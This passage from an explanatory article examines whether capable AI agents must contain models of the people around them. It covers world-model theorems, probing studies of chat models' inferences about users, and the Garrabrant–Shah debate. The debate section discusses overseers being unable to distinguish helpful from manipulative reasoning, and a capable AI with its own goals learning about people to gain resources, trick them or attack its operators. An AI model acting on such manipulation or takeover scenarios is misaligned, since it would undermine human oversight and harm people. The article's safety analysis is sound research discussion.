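| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

With ten waits, a robot that always chooses the better light switches from red to green at r = 3. The observer can conclude that the probability is between 25.9 and 35.5 per cent, because any other value would change where the robot switches. With 100 waits, the robot switches at r = 30, which narrows the range to 29.6 to 30.6 per cent. If the robot may choose the worse light when that light's chance of success is at least 90 per cent of the better one's (δ = 0.1), the range for ten waits widens only to 25.0 to 36.5 per cent.

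Richens and colleagues recover the whole world model by repeating this kind of test for every action and every pair of states. The observer needs to see only the agent's choices, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training. They also note that an accurate model can serve goals other than the ones it was learned for. For example, the probability that helps the robot choose a light would also help it plan how to get in the person's way.

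Now suppose that the robot only sorts parcels in a room the person never enters. None of its goals depend on the person, so the theorem implies nothing about whether it has a model of the person. The same may be true even if the robot has to get past the person. If its goal is to reach the other side eventually, it can keep trying until the doorway is clear, whether the person blocks it 10 or 90 per cent of the time. The theorem yields a model of the person only if the robot does well at goals where that difference matters.

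### Competence in some places and not others

Real agents are rarely good at everything, which is a problem for the theorem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions without randomness, using only the current state and goal, then for any fixed δ below 1 there is some goal on which it does worse than δ allows. Such an agent cannot satisfy the theorem's assumption at every depth.

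They therefore test an agent on goals whose best possible chance of success depends on a single probability P. If the agent does well on these, with δ below 0.5, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.3, n = 10 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 8.3 percentage points. So an agent can have an accurate model of the person in the doorway and a completely wrong model of the rest of the building, or the reverse. The test compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it can confirm a model of a person only if someone has already measured how that person behaves.

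Experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that, in practice, an environment's probabilities can be recovered even from agents with uneven competence. The researchers trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

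### Randomised agents and hidden facts

The original theorem covers only agents that see everything and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions. For an agent that may randomise, n tries give an estimate with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)L / n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)]

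In the corridor, 100 waits would give an error of at most 7.4 percentage points for δ = 0.1 and 10.9 points for δ = 0.4. The result requires δ to be below 0.5, because a robot that knew nothing about the person could choose its light by tossing a coin and always have at least half the best possible chance of success.

The extension also covers a robot whose camera shows the same image whatever happens. The goals concern where the person actually is, even if the camera doesn't show it. With unlimited time, the robot can complete its waits by moving at random. It still has to choose the right light at the start, which requires information about how often the person steps in.

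Cifuentes notes that the argument fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long. The first exception matters here because people's wants and beliefs are hidden. An assistant that reliably achieved goals about whether customers were satisfied would need information about their satisfaction. If its goals concerned only customers' ratings, it might need to predict only those ratings.

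### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not apply to agents that plan only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that cannot be used to bound the environment's probabilities. A robot trying to get through a door on its next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem also does not apply to narrow agents, including poker programs, whose only goal is to win chips.

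The theorem also allows an agent to miss rare behaviour. If the person steps into the doorway only 1 per cent of the time and n is 101, the permitted error is 1.4 percentage points, so the robot could treat the event as impossible. Rare actions, such as crossing a road away from a crosswalk, can matter most for safety.

A model can predict behaviour without representing a mind. The robot's choices reveal how often the person steps in, but a door that jammed 30 per cent of the time would lead to the same choices. The proof doesn't require the robot to represent why the person is there or what they want. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

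People also adapt to an agent, as the Overcooked players did when they learned the self-play agent's route. The theorem assumes that the probability stays at 30 per cent through all 100 waits, but a real person might soon start giving way to the robot. Making the person's memories part of the state could restore the assumption, but those memories are hidden and including them would make the number of states enormous.

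The recovered model also describes only the environment in which the agent is competent, which for Gigaflow's policy is traffic made up of copies of itself. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Kumar and Garrabrant's conjecture about training in generated worlds.

### What chat models infer about their users

Chat models are among the broadest AI systems in use, but they can't show whether breadth alone produces a model of people. They are trained on human writing, and much of their information about people may come from that text, as with the language models that played poker. Researchers can still ask whether a chat model forms an implicit model of its current user.

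Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a model of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had an assigned age, gender, education level or social class. To each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and trained linear probes on the network's activations at that point. On new conversations, the best probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate.

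The researchers also added a trait's direction to the activations in ten of the network's layers. For each trait, they asked the model 30 questions under two opposite settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 then judged which answer came from which setting and was right 93 to 100 per cent of the time. In one case, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's class to low, the model said there were no direct flights.

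However, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the network represents the user. Garg trained a classifier that only counted short sequences of text in the same conversations, and it was 92 to 98 per cent accurate. The imaginary users had been written to reveal their traits, so the words alone were enough to identify those traits. Chen and colleagues had argued that the network does represent the user because the probes were more accurate in later layers, but those layers may simply have gathered more of the conversation's words at the point where the probe read the activations.

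The interventions are better evidence, because a word count can't explain why changing the activations changes the answers. They show that the network can adjust its answers to a trait it represents, though a large artificial change to the activations may not resemble what happens in an ordinary conversation.

Chen and colleagues also tried the probes with 19 real users and reported an average accuracy of 78 per cent for age, gender and education after six turns. Always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have averaged at least 82 per cent, because all 19 had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Some of the wrong guesses were more informative. One man who asked what to wear to a party was offered dresses while the probe indicated that the model represented him as a woman.

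Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided written-in clues by training probes only on introductions in which users stated a trait or gave no information. They then tested three chat models on conversations where the user mentioned stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent.

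The models almost never named the stereotyped group when users asked directly about their own race or gender, but they sometimes did when the request was indirect. When a user who had discussed such topics asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stereotypes sometimes overrode what users had said about themselves, and the probes showed Llama assigning the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of these conversations. The researchers could largely correct this by adding the probe's direction for the stated group. Steering towards "no information" when the user had stated nothing worked badly, and generally made indirect answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

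These conversations came from templates with a stereotyped topic in every round. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used real conversations with people who had reported their own traits, and asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to infer these traits from a single conversation. The table compares the model's score with the score from always guessing the most common group.

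| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi did better than this simple guess only for gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on two smaller models usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but their scores were low. When the researchers added questions about what salary to ask for, the significant differences in recommended salary between the most distinct demographic groups averaged about $360. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000, and their topic predicted it better than the user's traits did.

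A single conversation may contain too little information for a reliable guess. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models inferred such traits from social media posts almost as well as people did. The evidence suggests that chat models can form a rough picture of a user when the text contains strong cues, and that this can affect their answers, but it doesn't show that they routinely form an accurate picture.

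### Could advanced AI do without human models?

Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the vase and Overcooked papers, debated this question in February 2021. Garrabrant thought it plausible that a very capable system working on a subject such as physics would be significantly easier to make safe than one that models people. He saw a small but real chance that such systems could be enough to protect the world from the dangers of advanced AI.

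His main reason for avoiding human models was now the difficulty of inspecting a system's reasoning, which had not been his main reason when he and Kumar first made the argument. A system that helps people and one that manipulates them both have to think about people, so an overseer would struggle to tell them apart. If a system is not supposed to model people at all, the overseer only has to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people.

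Shah agreed that some tasks bring a system close to manipulation, and that perhaps nobody should build AI for them. But he argued that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, so a marketing system would learn far more about them than a physics system would, regardless of how people trained them. Garrabrant replied that a system can also learn about people from human oversight, for example when they judge how a physics system reasons as well as whether its answers are right.

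Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. He guessed, purely for illustration, that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a marketing system only 1 per cent more.

The same point is an objection to Garrabrant's proposal. Shah later argued that avoiding human models rules out human oversight of a system's reasoning, and that such oversight could make AI much safer. The system would have to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and its reasoning might be alien to people and hard for them to check. Garrabrant acknowledged that this risk might be larger than the risk of using human models, but replied that the two approaches are dangerous in such different ways that researchers should study both.

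Shah and Garrabrant agreed that AI without human models was unlikely to be enough. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, as proof that such AI can do some science. He doubted that it could learn scientific reasoning in general, which seemed much easier to learn from people, and he judged an approach based on human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every existing plan, so he thought a neglected one with unknown risks was worth exploring. He suggested that AI without human models might help develop brain-scanning technology, but admitted that he could not explain well how it would solve the larger problem.

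Shah also questioned whether the protection would last. A system that knows little about people would have trouble tricking them, but a far more capable one with its own goals might study the outside world to get more resources and quickly learn about the people in it. Its training would not have made it want to help them. Garrabrant answered that he saw systems that know little about people as a temporary step. He was less sure about another problem, that powerful AI might have to reason about agents in general. An audience member suggested that such a system could attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human.

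The world-model theorem supports part of each position. It gives no reason to expect a model of people in a system whose goals concern only physics, which fits both Garrabrant's hope and Shah's view that the task matters most. But a system that could carry out any long task people gave it would have many goals that depend on what people do, and it would need information about people to achieve those goals reliably.

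Garrabrant's approach also needs a reliable way to detect whether a system models people. He thought 20 years of work might make it possible to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or people. Even in an open chat model, the accuracy of probes for four user traits did not settle that question.
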